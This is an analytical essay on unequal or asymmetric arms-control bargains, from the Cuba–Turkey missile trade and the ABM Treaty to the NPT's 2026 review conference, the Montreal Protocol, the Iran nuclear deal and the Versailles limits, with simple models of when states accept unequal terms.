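| Each weapon helps its owner more than it alarms the rival | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 9 | None |
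| A's weapon is valuable to A, B's is cheap to B | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 2 to 3 |
| Zero-sum contest | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 6 | None |

Suppose each side values each of its own weapons at 2 and the removal of each of the other side's weapons at 3. In a one-for-one trade, each side loses 2 and gains 3. If the values are reversed, no rate suits both sides, because A wants at least 1.5 of B's weapons for each of its own and B will give at most 0.67. A trade can also work when A's weapon is worth more to A than its removal is to B, provided that B hardly needs what it offers in return. For example, suppose A's weapon is worth 4 to A and its removal is worth 3 to B, while each of B's weapons is worth 1 to B and its removal is worth 2 to A. If B gives up 2.5 weapons for each of A's, A loses 4 and gains 5, while B loses 2.5 and gains 3.

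In a zero-sum contest, whatever one party loses the other gains, so cA equals gB and cB equals gA. The two products are therefore equal, and the bounds meet at a single rate, here 0.67. Trading at that rate leaves both parties where they started, and any other rate makes one of them worse off.

Doubling all of A's values would double both products without changing which is larger, so the parties don't need a common unit of value. They do have to agree on a rate, and they can fail to do so even when many rates would benefit both. In the first example, a rate of 1.4 gives A a net gain of 2.2 for each unit A gives up, but gives B only 0.2. Both parties also have reason to exaggerate what their own weapons are worth to them. If each claimed a c of 3 instead of 2, both products would be 9 and the trade would seem impossible.

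Each party compares a deal with no deal, so it loses almost nothing by giving up a weapon it is about to retire anyway. Williams (2016) notes in *Russia Still Needs Arms Control* that early in the New START talks, Russia was open to deeper cuts in missiles and bombers nearing the end of their service lives. The algebra also gives every unit the same value, which is reasonable for small trades but not when a deal would remove most of a force.

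### The missiles in Cuba and Turkey

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. On 27 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, demanded that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey in exchange for the removal of those in Cuba. President Kennedy publicly offered only a promise not to invade Cuba. That evening his brother Robert, the attorney general, privately told the Soviet ambassador that the missiles in Turkey would be gone within four or five months, but that this could not be part of any public deal. The Soviet Union withdrew 42 missiles from Cuba, and the United States removed its 15 Jupiter missiles from Turkey by April 1963.

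The Jupiters had little military value for the United States. They stood above ground, were slow to prepare for launch and would have been easy to destroy, and submarines could soon cover the same targets. Moscow saw them as a threat close to its border, and their vulnerability made them look like first-strike weapons. A trade needs weapons like these, which alarm the rival more than they help their owner.

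The political risk was much greater, because a public trade would have suggested that Washington would bargain away an ally's defences under pressure. Secrecy reduced that risk, but it also left many Americans believing for years that Kennedy had won through firmness alone, and it prevented Khrushchev from publicly claiming what he had gained. Lee (2022), in *Technology Acquisition and Arms Control*, uses the case to show that weapons placed with allies can provide leverage over a rival.

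The two governments also had an easier task than most arms negotiators, because each had to remove a known set of missiles only once. They did not have to maintain an exchange rate between weapons as their forces changed.

### Pairing missile defences with missiles

President Johnson proposed linking defensive and offensive weapons before the SALT talks began. Perkovich's *No Losers* quotes Johnson's secret letter of January 1967 to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin. Johnson wrote that he was under pressure to build missile defences and more missiles that could get through Soviet defences. He expected that if he did, Moscow would respond in kind, and both countries would incur "colossal costs" without becoming much safer.

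Kosygin was unpersuaded when they met that June, and argued that missile defences would save lives. Once the talks began, the Soviet Union wanted to start with a treaty on defences alone, because it feared that American technology would pull ahead. The United States refused to limit its defences unless the Soviet Union also limited its offensive missiles. In May 1971 the two governments agreed to negotiate on both together, and a year later they signed the ABM Treaty alongside the Interim Agreement, which froze missile launchers. The agreements set no formula for how many missiles an interceptor was worth. The ABM Treaty allowed each country 200 interceptors at two sites, which a 1974 protocol reduced to 100 at one site.

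The American delegation also stated that the United States could have grounds to leave the ABM Treaty if no fuller agreement on offensive weapons was reached within five years. Linking the two had helped to produce the deal, but the United States stayed in the treaty when the deadline passed in 1977 without such an agreement.

Johnson's reasoning proved only partly right. American planners had justified multiple warheads partly as a way to overwhelm Soviet defences. The treaty largely removed that reason, yet both countries went on to add thousands of warheads. Limiting defences may be necessary to restrain offensive weapons, but in this case it was not enough.

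### Reykjavik and the separation of issues

President Reagan revived the problem in 1983 with the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme for a shield against nuclear missiles. According to Tierney and Hickey's *Missile Defense Is Not a Substitute for Arms Control* (2021), Gorbachev feared he would have to keep building nuclear weapons to overwhelm the shield. In October 1985 the Soviet Union offered to cut long-range nuclear forces by half if the United States stopped the programme.

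The Heritage Foundation objected to this linkage in 1986. It argued that giving up SDI in return for deep cuts would make the cuts more dangerous, because SDI was insurance against Soviet cheating and a few hidden missiles matter more when there are fewer missiles overall.

Reagan and Gorbachev came close to a much larger deal at Reykjavik in October 1986. Their negotiators agreed in outline to cut long-range forces by half, to 1,600 missiles and bombers with 6,000 warheads, and to remove intermediate-range missiles from Europe. The leaders then discussed abolishing all nuclear weapons. But Gorbachev insisted that the United States confine SDI to laboratories for ten years, and Reagan refused. He offered to share the technology once it worked, but Gorbachev did not believe him.

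Neither Reagan nor Gorbachev could know what Reagan would give up by accepting limits on SDI, because the programme had not produced a weapon to deploy. Reagan valued it and Gorbachev feared it for what it might become. Reagan would not accept the limits even in return for a proposal to eliminate long-range weapons.

Gorbachev separated intermediate-range missiles from the dispute over SDI in February 1987, which made the INF Treaty possible. Soviet scientists had been telling him that cheap countermeasures could defeat a missile shield. The physicist Andrei Sakharov, whom Gorbachev had recently freed from internal exile, argued publicly that month for dropping the link between the two issues. If the scientists were right, stopping SDI was worth less to Moscow than Gorbachev had assumed. In 1989 the Soviet Union also stopped making START depend on a new agreement about missile defences.

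Moscow still regarded limits on missile defenses and limits on offensive weapons as connected. Before signing START I in 1991, it said that American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty could justify its own withdrawal from START. The United States left the ABM Treaty in June 2002, and the next day Russia announced that it was no longer bound by START II, a 1993 treaty that would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. But START II had never come into force, and Russia had just signed another treaty reducing deployed warheads, so the American withdrawal damaged the arrangement without ending cuts altogether.

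### Counting rules and freedom to mix

Negotiators can often avoid arguing over exchange rates between weapons by putting several kinds under one total and letting each country choose the mix. New START allowed each country 700 deployed missiles and bombers in any combination. A country that preferred submarines could deploy more submarine-launched missiles and fewer land-based ones without its rival having to agree that the swap was fair.

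The rules for counting weapons toward a total still set an exchange rate between them. New START counted each bomber as one warhead, the same as a single warhead on a missile. Sixty bombers that could each carry 20 weapons would have used 60 of a country's 1,550 permitted warheads, although they could carry 1,200. The usual justification is that bombers take hours to reach their targets and are therefore poor weapons for a surprise attack. START I similarly counted each American bomber with long-range cruise missiles as ten warheads, up to a set number of bombers, but allowed each to carry as many as 20. The 1930 naval compromise on cruisers had also valued a ton of one type above a ton of another.

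Treaties can also limit how a country divides its total among different weapons when the other side fears one of them in particular. Within its total of 6,000 warheads, START I allowed no more than 4,900 on ballistic missiles and no more than 1,540 on heavy ballistic missiles, which only the Soviet Union had.

Which weapons count toward a limit can matter more than the size of the cut. The Soviet offer of 1985 defined a "strategic" weapon as one that could strike the other country's territory. By that definition, according to the Heritage Foundation, the United States had 3,364 weapons and the Soviet Union had 2,504. Halving both totals would have left about 1,680 and 1,250, an apparent American advantage. But 1,149 of the American weapons were medium-range missiles and aircraft based in or near Europe or on carriers. If the United States kept all of these, it would have had only 531 long-range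 missiles and bombers against the Soviet Union's 1,250. If it kept 1,250 long-range missiles and bombers to match the Soviet Union, it could have kept only 430 of the 1,149.

The offer excluded about 2,000 Soviet medium-range missiles and aircraft, which could hit America's allies but not America. The Soviet definition had some logic, since an American bomb from a base in Europe would do as much damage as one from Nebraska. But it treated attacks on Western Europe as irrelevant to the balance, and the United States could not accept that while promising to defend its allies.

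### Trades that the nuclear powers could make now

Acton, MacDonald and Vaddi argue in *Reimagining Nuclear Arms Control* (2021) that it is becoming harder to write a single measure that serves American, Russian and Chinese interests at once. They propose negotiating several measures together, so that each government accepts some it dislikes in return for others it wants. Heather Williams likewise told the Fletcher Security Review that future arms control might consist of "asymmetric exchanges" and confidence-building measures instead of treaties, partly because the US Senate was unlikely to ratify another.

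One obvious trade would be American missile defences for Russian shorter-range nuclear weapons. Acton and colleagues cite American estimates that Russia has up to 2,000 warheads for such weapons, compared with about 230 American ones. Russia considers its conventional forces weaker than NATO's and relies on these weapons to compensate, so giving them up would be a major concession. The analyst Anya Fink doubts that Russia wants to negotiate over them at all, according to a summary by PIR Center (2021). Williams pointed out in 2016 that these weapons were also the only thing Russia could trade for the American concessions it wanted, and that many American allies would reject cuts in missile defences or in American shorter-range nuclear weapons.

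Acton and colleagues propose that the United States and Russia start by trading information. The United States would let Russia measure the top speed of its interceptors during test flights, which would help Russia judge whether they could catch its long-range missiles. Each country would also let the other inspect a few warhead storage sites to confirm that they were empty. American critics would probably say that revealing the interceptors' speed endangers national security, but Acton and colleagues reply that it would not meaningfully help anyone defeat the defences. Each side would give up little, but the exchange would not reduce the number of warheads or interceptors.

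A limit on all warheads would require a much larger American concession, such as limits on missile defence. It would also be hard to verify, because secrecy rules prevent inspectors from looking directly at warheads, so they would have to count storage containers. A country would usually gain nothing by claiming that an empty container held a warhead, since that would use up part of its allowance. But if it had to dismantle warheads, it could cheat by presenting empty containers and keeping the real warheads. Inspectors would therefore need a way to confirm that an object is a warhead without learning its design, and existing techniques are not ready for a treaty.

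Acton and colleagues propose that the United States and China jointly stop producing uranium and plutonium for weapons. The United States stopped production decades ago and has more than it needs, so the halt would mostly restrict China. In return, the United States could promise not to test or deploy missile defences in space. This seemed a small concession in 2021, when Acton and colleagues thought such defences were so difficult and expensive that the United States would probably never deploy a useful system. In January 2025, however, President Trump ordered the development of a national missile defence that includes interceptors in space. The United States would now give up more by accepting a ban, but China also has more reason to want one. The American promise would be easier to check, because other countries can observe tests in space but might need access to enrichment plants to confirm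 that production has stopped.

Perkovich suggests a broader trade between interceptors and missiles with ranges above 500 kilometres, whether nuclear or conventional. He would offer it to China first and perhaps later to Russia. The interceptors would matter much more to China than to Russia. The United States has 44 in Alaska and California for stopping long-range missiles. If it takes four to stop one warhead, they could stop 11. That is 0.6% of Russia's 1,796 deployed warheads but about a third of China's 34, although China could load many more from its stockpile. Washington also wants these interceptors to defend against North Korea, so giving them up would weaken that defence even if Russia and China posed no threat.

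Egel and Vaynman argue that the United States overvalues its missile defences, since many studies have found them of limited use. But if the defences work badly, Russia and China should not give up much to limit them either. The trade makes more sense if those countries fear that the defences might improve, or that a US first strike would leave them with so few missiles that even a weak defence could stop them.

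Similar disputes surround hypersonic weapons, which can manoeuvre through the atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound. Some are gliders launched on ballistic missiles. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fitting Hypersonic Weapons into the Nuclear Arms Control Regime*, American officials became much keener to limit them once Russia had fielded its Avangard glider while the United States was still years from deploying its own. Russia was willing to count hypersonic missiles under New START, but FlightGlobal reports that it would discuss them only if the United States accepted limits on missile defences, which Washington repeatedly rejected.

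Counting rules could cover some of these weapons without a trade. The Arms Control Association (2021) describes a proposal by Vaddi and Acton to include long-range, ground-launched gliders in the main limits of a successor to New START, whether or not they carry nuclear warheads. Williams's *Asymmetric arms control and strategic stability* (2019) considers several scenarios for limiting gliders on unequal terms.

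Lee objects that such proposals, including Williams's, do not establish which danger they are meant to reduce. A country would need only a few hypersonic missiles to destroy air defences in a surprise attack, and it might not buy many anyway, since each US Army missile costs an estimated $106 million. A cap on numbers would therefore do little. Lee also thinks that long-range gliders such as Avangard may make war less likely by assuring Russia that it can retaliate despite American defences. If so, the United States would gain little by making concessions to get Russia to remove them, and should concentrate on the short-range weapons that make a quick regional attack more tempting. A new treaty limiting missile defences might reduce the demand for long-range gliders, but it would have to deal with those already in service and win 67 votes in the Senate.

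Acton and colleagues also propose counting one defensive system toward a limit on offensive weapons. China, Russia and the United States would each have the same limit on their total number of bombers, submarine missile tubes and launchers for ground-based missiles with ranges above 475 kilometres. The United States would count its Aegis Ashore launchers in Europe, which fire defensive interceptors but which Russia suspects could also fire cruise missiles. In return, Russia and China would agree to leave sea-launched cruise missiles and gliders out of the total. The 475-kilometre threshold would cover the Russian missile at the centre of the INF Treaty dispute without forcing Moscow to admit that it had broken the treaty.

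In 2021 the three countries seemed to have roughly equal numbers of the weapons this total would cover, though the estimates for Russia and China were very uncertain. The limit would be slightly above the largest force, so no country would have to make cuts. Many American officials would probably want to build more regional missiles before accepting the limit. Acton and colleagues doubt that such a buildup would work well, because allies might refuse to host the missiles and rivals might respond by building more of their own.

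Perkovich writes that American presidents usually also have to fund weapons that such deals do not limit, to win the support of military leaders and Congress. In 1972 Senator Stuart Symington complained that the Nixon administration was using SALT to "sandbag the Congress into heavy additional arms expenditures". A president can also start a weapons programme as a bargaining chip and then find that Congress, the armed services or the manufacturers will not agree to give it up.

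## Different duties for different groups of states

Two governments can bargain over how many interceptors a missile is worth, but a treaty with nearly 200 members can't set a separate number for each, so it usually sorts them into classes with different duties. Much of the bargaining is then about where to draw the lines between classes and what to offer the countries with heavier duties.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

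The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had all done so, China most recently, in October 1964. Every other member is a non-nuclear-weapon state, whatever it builds later. India first tested a device in 1974, so it could join only by agreeing not to have nuclear weapons.

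A fixed date gave countries no reason to test a bomb in the hope of a better status. It also made the classes permanent, because any amendment needs the consent of all five nuclear states. The main articles in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* divide the duties as follows.

| Article | Nuclear-weapon states | Non-nuclear-weapon states |
|---|---|---|
| I and II | Must not give nuclear weapons to anyone or help a non-nuclear state make them | Must not make or receive nuclear weapons or seek help in making them |
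| III | No duty to accept inspections | Must accept inspection of all their peaceful nuclear material |
| IV | May use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes | Same right, with a promise of help from countries able to give it |
| VI | Must negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament | Same duty |
| X | May leave with three months' notice if their supreme interests are at stake | Same right |

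The UN's International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out the inspections. Article IV offers states access to civilian nuclear technology in return for giving up weapons, and some proposals would copy this exchange for AI. This access also creates a risk, because the centrifuges that make reactor fuel can also make bomb material.

Non-nuclear members also gain from each other's restraint, because a country that gives up nuclear weapons is safer if its neighbours do the same. The nuclear states don't have to give anything up for this. Some countries did not think it was enough at first. According to the IAEA, four countries voted against the text in the UN General Assembly and 21 abstained, including India, Brazil, Argentina and France. Brazil, Argentina and France joined in the 1990s.

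The treaty originally ran for 25 years, after which a majority of members would decide whether to extend it. In May 1995 they extended it indefinitely. The non-nuclear states gave up their strongest means of pressing for disarmament, the threat to let the treaty lapse.

The non-nuclear states have long complained that the nuclear states have not kept their side of the bargain. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) reports a total of 12,241 nuclear warheads in January 2025, about 90% of them American or Russian. The nuclear states can reply that Article VI sets no deadline, binds every member, and requires negotiations, not a result. They can also point out that the total has fallen by more than 80% from around 70,000 in the mid-1980s. But the International Court of Justice, in a 1996 advisory opinion, found a duty to conclude disarmament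 negotiations as well as to pursue them.

The reply about the wording is fair, but it is weaker now that New START has expired and no talks on a replacement are under way. The nuclear states also disagree about which of them should act. At the 2026 review conference, the American delegate said that all five had responsibilities under Article VI and that the United States had proposed talks among them. China's delegate answered that the United States was trying to shift its "special and primary responsibilities" onto others.

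Enforcement is also unequal. The IAEA's board can report a non-nuclear state to the Security Council for breaking its inspection agreement. There is no similar procedure for enforcing Article VI, and all five nuclear states can veto the Council's decisions.

### The 2026 review conference

Members met in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026 to review the treaty. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the five nuclear states criticized one another in public but worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft outcome. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists passages that were removed or weakened, including those on no first use, a successor to New START, and the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely did not mean keeping weapons indefinitely.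 Supporters of the nuclear test ban managed to keep a call for the nuclear states to ratify it.

The final dispute was about Iran. The United States insisted on a line saying Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, saw no consensus and never put the text forward for adoption. The conference was the third in a row to fail, according to AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026).

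Viet also tried to save the part on improving future reviews, under which the nuclear states would have discussed their national reports with other members. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) says Russia, China and Iran blocked this too. Disarmament was not the immediate cause of the failure, but the nuclear states had already removed much of what they would have had to do.

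Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned them afterwards that they were wrong to expect non-proliferation to last without disarmament. So far, non-proliferation has largely lasted. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today, including India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the treaty, and North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003. The treaty isn't the only reason, since many countries could rely on an ally's nuclear weapons. But non-nuclear members have complained about Article VI for decades and stayed, which suggests that most of them value their neighbours' restraint more than the promise of disarmament.

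### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 also gives two groups of countries different duties, but the difference shrinks over time. It limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, above all the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans. The first version required developed countries to freeze their CFC consumption at the 1986 level and then halve it by the end of the 1990s. Developing countries could delay these steps by ten years if they used less than 0.3 kg of the controlled chemicals per person each year, compared with more than 1 kg in the United States.

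The grace period left room for a large increase in use. China and India together had about 1.9 billion people and used very little. If both had increased their use to 0.3 kg per person, they would have consumed about 570,000 tonnes a year, around half of world use in 1986. Neither country joined at first. They argued that rich countries had caused the damage and should pay for the alternatives.

In London in 1990, members agreed to create a fund to pay developing countries' "incremental costs", meaning the extra cost of doing without the chemicals. For example, the fund could pay to replace a refrigerator factory's equipment but not to expand the factory. The fund started with $160 million for three years, and developed countries promised another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

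Donors can't set the fund's terms alone, because seven developed and seven developing countries sit on its executive committee and any vote needs a majority of each group. In the London changes, the parties also acknowledged that developing countries' ability to comply would depend on receiving the money and technology. A country that did not receive enough could say so, and the others could not start proceedings against it until they had considered its case. But staying out had a disadvantage too, since members stopped trading in the chemicals with non-members.

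Under the Montreal Protocol, developed countries tightened their own schedule and ended nearly all CFC consumption by 1996. Developing countries had to freeze their CFC consumption in 1999, halve it by 2005 and end it by 2010. The limit is now the same for everyone, and every member of the United Nations has joined the protocol.

Countries report their own figures, but scientists can also measure the chemicals in the air. In 2018 they found that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after China acted against illegal producers.

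A grace period for weapons would be much harder to accept. Chinese factories that used CFCs for another decade damaged the ozone layer, but they didn't give China a military advantage. If a rival could build missiles for ten more years while others stopped, it might be ahead when the limits became equal and then refuse to comply. Industry had also found substitutes for most uses of CFCs, so developing countries only had to switch to another way of making the same products.

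### The 2015 Iran nuclear deal

Iran's July 2015 deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China limited only Iran's nuclear programme, in return for relief from sanctions. Most power reactors use uranium containing 3% to 5% of the isotope uranium-235, and a bomb usually needs about 90%, so E3/EU+3 and Iran's *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015) restricted both the level of enrichment and the means Iran could use to enrich uranium further.

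| Subject | Limit on Iran | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges at Natanz | 5,060 first-generation machines | 10 years |
| Level of enrichment | 3.67% | 15 years |
| Stockpile of enriched uranium | 300 kg | 15 years |
| Underground site at Fordow | No enrichment and no nuclear material | 15 years |
| Production of uranium ore concentrate | IAEA monitoring | 25 years |

American officials estimated that Iran would need about a year to make enough material for one bomb under these limits, up from two or three months before the deal. The deal's wording avoided presenting Iran as a defeated country. The text described the limits as "voluntary measures", said they set no precedent for other countries, and said that Iran's programme would be treated like that of any other non-nuclear member of the NPT.

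The other countries lifted sanctions once the IAEA had confirmed that Iran had taken the first steps. They also wanted a way to restore UN sanctions without Russia or China being able to block it. Under the procedure known as snapback, a country with a complaint first had to go through about 35 days of dispute resolution. It could then notify the Security Council, and the old sanctions would return unless the Council passed a resolution within 30 days to keep them lifted. Vetoing that resolution would bring the sanctions back, so Russia and China could not use a veto to prevent their return.

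Iran had no comparable protection if the United States broke its promises. It could only stop keeping its own, and it stated in the text that it would treat new or restored sanctions as grounds for doing so.

Trump took the United States out of the deal on 8 May 2018. In *Remarks on the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2018), he complained that the deal had given up sanctions when American leverage was greatest, ignored Iran's missiles and its support for armed groups, and would leave Iran close to a bomb even if it complied. His objection to the expiry dates had some merit, because Iran could legally have expanded enrichment after them. But leaving the deal gave Iran a reason to do so much sooner. Iran was keeping its commitments at the time, as the head of the IAEA confirmed the next day in *Statement by IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano Following President Trump's Announcement* (2018).

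Iran kept to the limits for about another year and began to exceed them in 2019. By September 2025 it had 48 times the permitted amount of enriched uranium, according to a statement by the British, French and German foreign ministers, E3 (2025). That included enough highly enriched uranium for about ten bombs. The three governments had started snapback on 28 August. They had offered to delay it if Iran held talks with Washington, complied with inspections and acted on the stockpile, but Iran did not accept.

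Only Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted to keep the sanctions lifted, according to Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*, and the sanctions returned on 27 September. Iran argued that the Europeans had no right to use snapback because they had effectively abandoned the deal themselves, as bne IntelliNews' *EU and UK reimpose nuclear sanctions on Iran following snapback mechanism activation* reported. Snapback worked as its designers intended, but it didn't bring Iran back into compliance. The United States had restored its own sanctions seven years earlier, so Iran had much less to lose.

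By then, force had largely replaced the bargain. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and began a wider war on 28 February 2026. Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026) dates a ceasefire to 8 April and a memorandum on ending the war to 18 June. The memorandum proposed another exchange of nuclear limits for sanctions relief. According to American officials in AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026), Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium, and the United States would waive sanctions without permanently ending them. The two governments missed the 17 August deadline they had set for a final agreement.

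In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* (2026). Inspectors visited Iranian facilities almost daily before the June 2025 attacks. They now can't establish the location or condition of 440.9 kg of uranium close to bomb grade, as The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026) reported in November. The IAEA has noted regular vehicle traffic at the tunnels in Isfahan where it believes Iran keeps this uranium, according to Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026).

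Trump said on 12 November that the United States did not need a deal. Washington had been demanding that Iran eliminate its enriched uranium stockpile and promise in writing never to resume enrichment, according to Hindustan Times' *US-Iran nuclear talks hit deadlock over enriched uranium stockpile, military escalation feared*. The Iranian foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, was willing to discuss the stockpile but not to send it abroad, and asked why Iran should sign something the other side might break within two months. On 5 December he said talks were still possible if Washington was serious, and that the June memorandum could be their basis.

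### The Versailles limits and the demand for equality

Germany accepted the limits in the Treaty of Versailles of 1919 because the Allies threatened to invade if it did not sign. The treaty limited the German army to 100,000 long-service volunteers and banned tanks, military aircraft, submarines and poison gas. The navy could keep six old battleships, and no German troops could enter the Rhineland, the region bordering France and Belgium.

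The treaty presented these restrictions as a step towards "a general limitation of the armaments of all nations". Like Article VI of the NPT, this promise had no date and no numbers. German governments treated it as the victors' half of a bargain, which the victors had failed to keep. Germany evaded the limits long before Hitler came to power, and from the mid-1920s it secretly trained pilots and tank crews in the Soviet Union. Allied inspectors left Germany in 1927, and the last occupying troops left the Rhineland in 1930.

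About 60 countries met in Geneva in February 1932 for the World Disarmament Conference. Germany demanded equality of rights, which meant the others had to either reduce their arms to its level or let it build up to theirs. France, with about 42 million people to Germany's 65 million, wanted guarantees of help against an attack before it reduced its army.

President Hoover tried to break the deadlock in June with a plan to cut the world's armaments by nearly a third. It would have abolished tanks, bombers and large mobile guns, and cut the treaty tonnage of battleships by a third and of cruisers by a quarter. For armies, Hoover separated the troops a country needed to keep order from those it kept for defence. He based the first group on the Versailles limit of 100,000 soldiers for every 65 million people, and proposed to cut the second by a third.

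Suppose a country with Germany's population had an army of 400,000. It could have counted 100,000 of them as police and would have had to cut the other 300,000 to 200,000, leaving 300,000 in all. Germany's whole army of 100,000 counted as police, so it would have had nothing to cut. The other country's advantage would have fallen from 4:1 to 3:1, which would have helped Germany but left it far from equal.

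Italy accepted the plan, but Britain objected to the cruiser cuts, Japan opposed the naval reductions, and France still wanted guarantees first. The conference passed a vague resolution in July. Germany stayed away until December, when the other major powers recognised its claim to equality within a system that would give security to all.

Hitler became chancellor the following month. In March 1933 Britain proposed a common ceiling of 200,000 troops in Europe for Germany, France, Italy and Poland, with extra French and Italian troops overseas. That would have doubled the German army and cut the French one. France then wanted a trial period of about four years before it reduced its forces, and Britain and the United States supported a version of this. Germany left the conference and the League of Nations in October, and the conference broke up in June 1934 without a treaty.

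Hitler would very probably have rearmed whatever the conference offered. But the other powers had accepted equality in principle before he took office, which made it harder for them to justify enforcing the old limits when he broke them. He openly rejected the limits in 1935, and within a year Britain had agreed to a larger German navy and German troops had entered the Rhineland.

### Bought and imposed limits

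Iran, like Germany, accepted limits under pressure. Sanctions had badly damaged Iran's economy, and what the other countries gave in return for the 2015 limits was partly relief from harm they had caused. But Iran could have refused and continued to live under sanctions, and it negotiated over the level, length and wording of each limit. Germany's delegates at Versailles could do little more than submit written objections.

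The two countries also had different reasons to comply after signing. Iran stood to lose trade and oil revenue if it broke the deal, and it kept to the limits while it was receiving those benefits and for about a year after the United States left. The Versailles treaty gave Germany no continuing reward for staying disarmed, so compliance depended on the Allies' willingness to punish violations, which declined as their troops went home. A limit can therefore fail when other states stop providing the benefits that secured it or lose interest in enforcing it.

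Imposed limits can work while enforcement lasts. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. Inspectors, backed by sanctions and the threat of force, found and destroyed much of what Iraq had. But Iraq hid and secretly destroyed other weapons, and could not convince the United States that they were gone. The United States invaded in 2003 and found no active stockpiles.

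Germany later accepted unequal limits in a very different bargain. In 1990 it promised to cut its armed forces to 370,000 within three to four years and reaffirmed that it would not have nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. In return it obtained unification, full sovereignty and the withdrawal of Soviet troops. It made the cut by the end of 1994 and has stayed within the limit since, though for most of that time it had little desire for larger forces.

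## What makes states accept unequal limits and keep to them

Germany accepted a limit of 370,000 troops in 1990 because refusing would have put its unification at risk. Any government considering an arms limit similarly compares the deal with what it expects to happen without one. Unequal terms can therefore leave both parties better off than no agreement, even when equal terms would leave one of them worse off.

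### Comparing a limit with an arms race

This comparison depends on the balance each party expects in the future. Suppose A has 60% of two rivals' combined strength today, and both expect an unlimited race to raise that to 70%. Suppose also that each considers the expense of the race as bad as losing five percentage points. A will then accept any limit that leaves it with at least 65%, and B will accept any limit that leaves A with no more than 75%. A would therefore refuse a freeze at today's 60%, even though it would save both sides money, but both would accept a fixed ratio of 7 to 3.

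A and B can't reach an agreement if they disagree about who would win the race. If A expects to reach 70% and B expects A to fall to 50%, A will want at least 65% and B will offer at most 55%. Both would rather race, even though at least one of them is wrong about the result.

This helps explain why Japan accepted 60% in 1922, when by Hughes's count of unfinished ships it was already closer to 50%. It also helps explain why China refuses to freeze an arsenal that is still growing.

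The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that because war takes lives and money, there is usually some settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) applies the same reasoning to arms. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its militaries in 2016, or 2.2% of its output. Rivals could in principle agree on the military balance they expect to reach anyway and save the money they would have spent on reaching it. They rarely do, so something must usually prevent such agreements.

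### The ability to build more

A state has more reason to accept a lower limit than its rival's if the rival could otherwise build a much larger force and seems willing to pay for it. John Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* describes how in 1971 the Pentagon wanted the United States to have four missile-defence sites for every Soviet one, because it expected Congress to fund four. The Soviet delegation held to the equal terms Washington had proposed a year earlier, and the American delegation retreated to two for one and finally to equality. Congress had come within one vote of refusing the first phase of the system, so Moscow had little reason to fear a large American lead.

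The weaker party's ability to build matters too. Lippert and Becker found that stronger parties mostly made concessions when they were short of resources. They coded Britain as having no such shortage in the Anglo-German agreement, yet it let Germany expand its fleet from 14% to 35% of British naval tonnage. Britain expected Germany to build the ships with or without its consent.

Capacity to build still matters after signing because it determines how quickly a party could build past the limits. In Albertson's view (*Closing the Gap*, 2022), the most important numerical gap between the United States and Russia is in their nuclear production complexes, which New START did not limit.

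### Compensation

Maurer lists four reasons why a state might sign a deal that favours its rival. The rival might deceive it. A politically weak leader might want the credit at home, which is how some observers explain Gorbachev's concessions. The two sides might gain different advantages, as when Japan accepted fewer battleships and the United States gave up fortifying its Pacific bases. Finally, the two sides might disagree about the deal's long-term effects.

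Only the third reason involves compensation. It is the most promising basis for a lasting deal because neither party has to be mistaken or desperate. The timing of the compensation matters, because a benefit delivered once is harder to withdraw than one that must continue. Germany received unification in 1990 and nobody could easily take it back, but the United States could end Iran's sanctions relief in a day.

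### Tolerance for relative loss

Even a state that gains from a deal may refuse it if its rival gains more. Joseph Grieco expressed this in 1988 with a formula for how a state values a deal:

U = V − k × (W − V)

In Grieco's model, a state values a deal at its own gain minus k times the amount by which its rival gains more, where k measures how much that gap worries the state. Suppose A would gain 3 and B would gain 5. If k is 1, A values the deal at 3 − (1 × 2) = 1 and accepts. If k is 2, A values it at 3 − (2 × 2) = −1 and refuses. Grieco expected k to be low between allies and high between enemies.

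Duncan Snidal replied in 1991 that this concern is strongest when only two states matter. When there are several rivals, two that cooperate can both gain on the others, and a state that refuses every unequal bargain may fall behind all of them. His argument is less reassuring when two of three powers are aligned. If the United States faces Russia and China together, as some American officials expect, the contest is close to two-sided.

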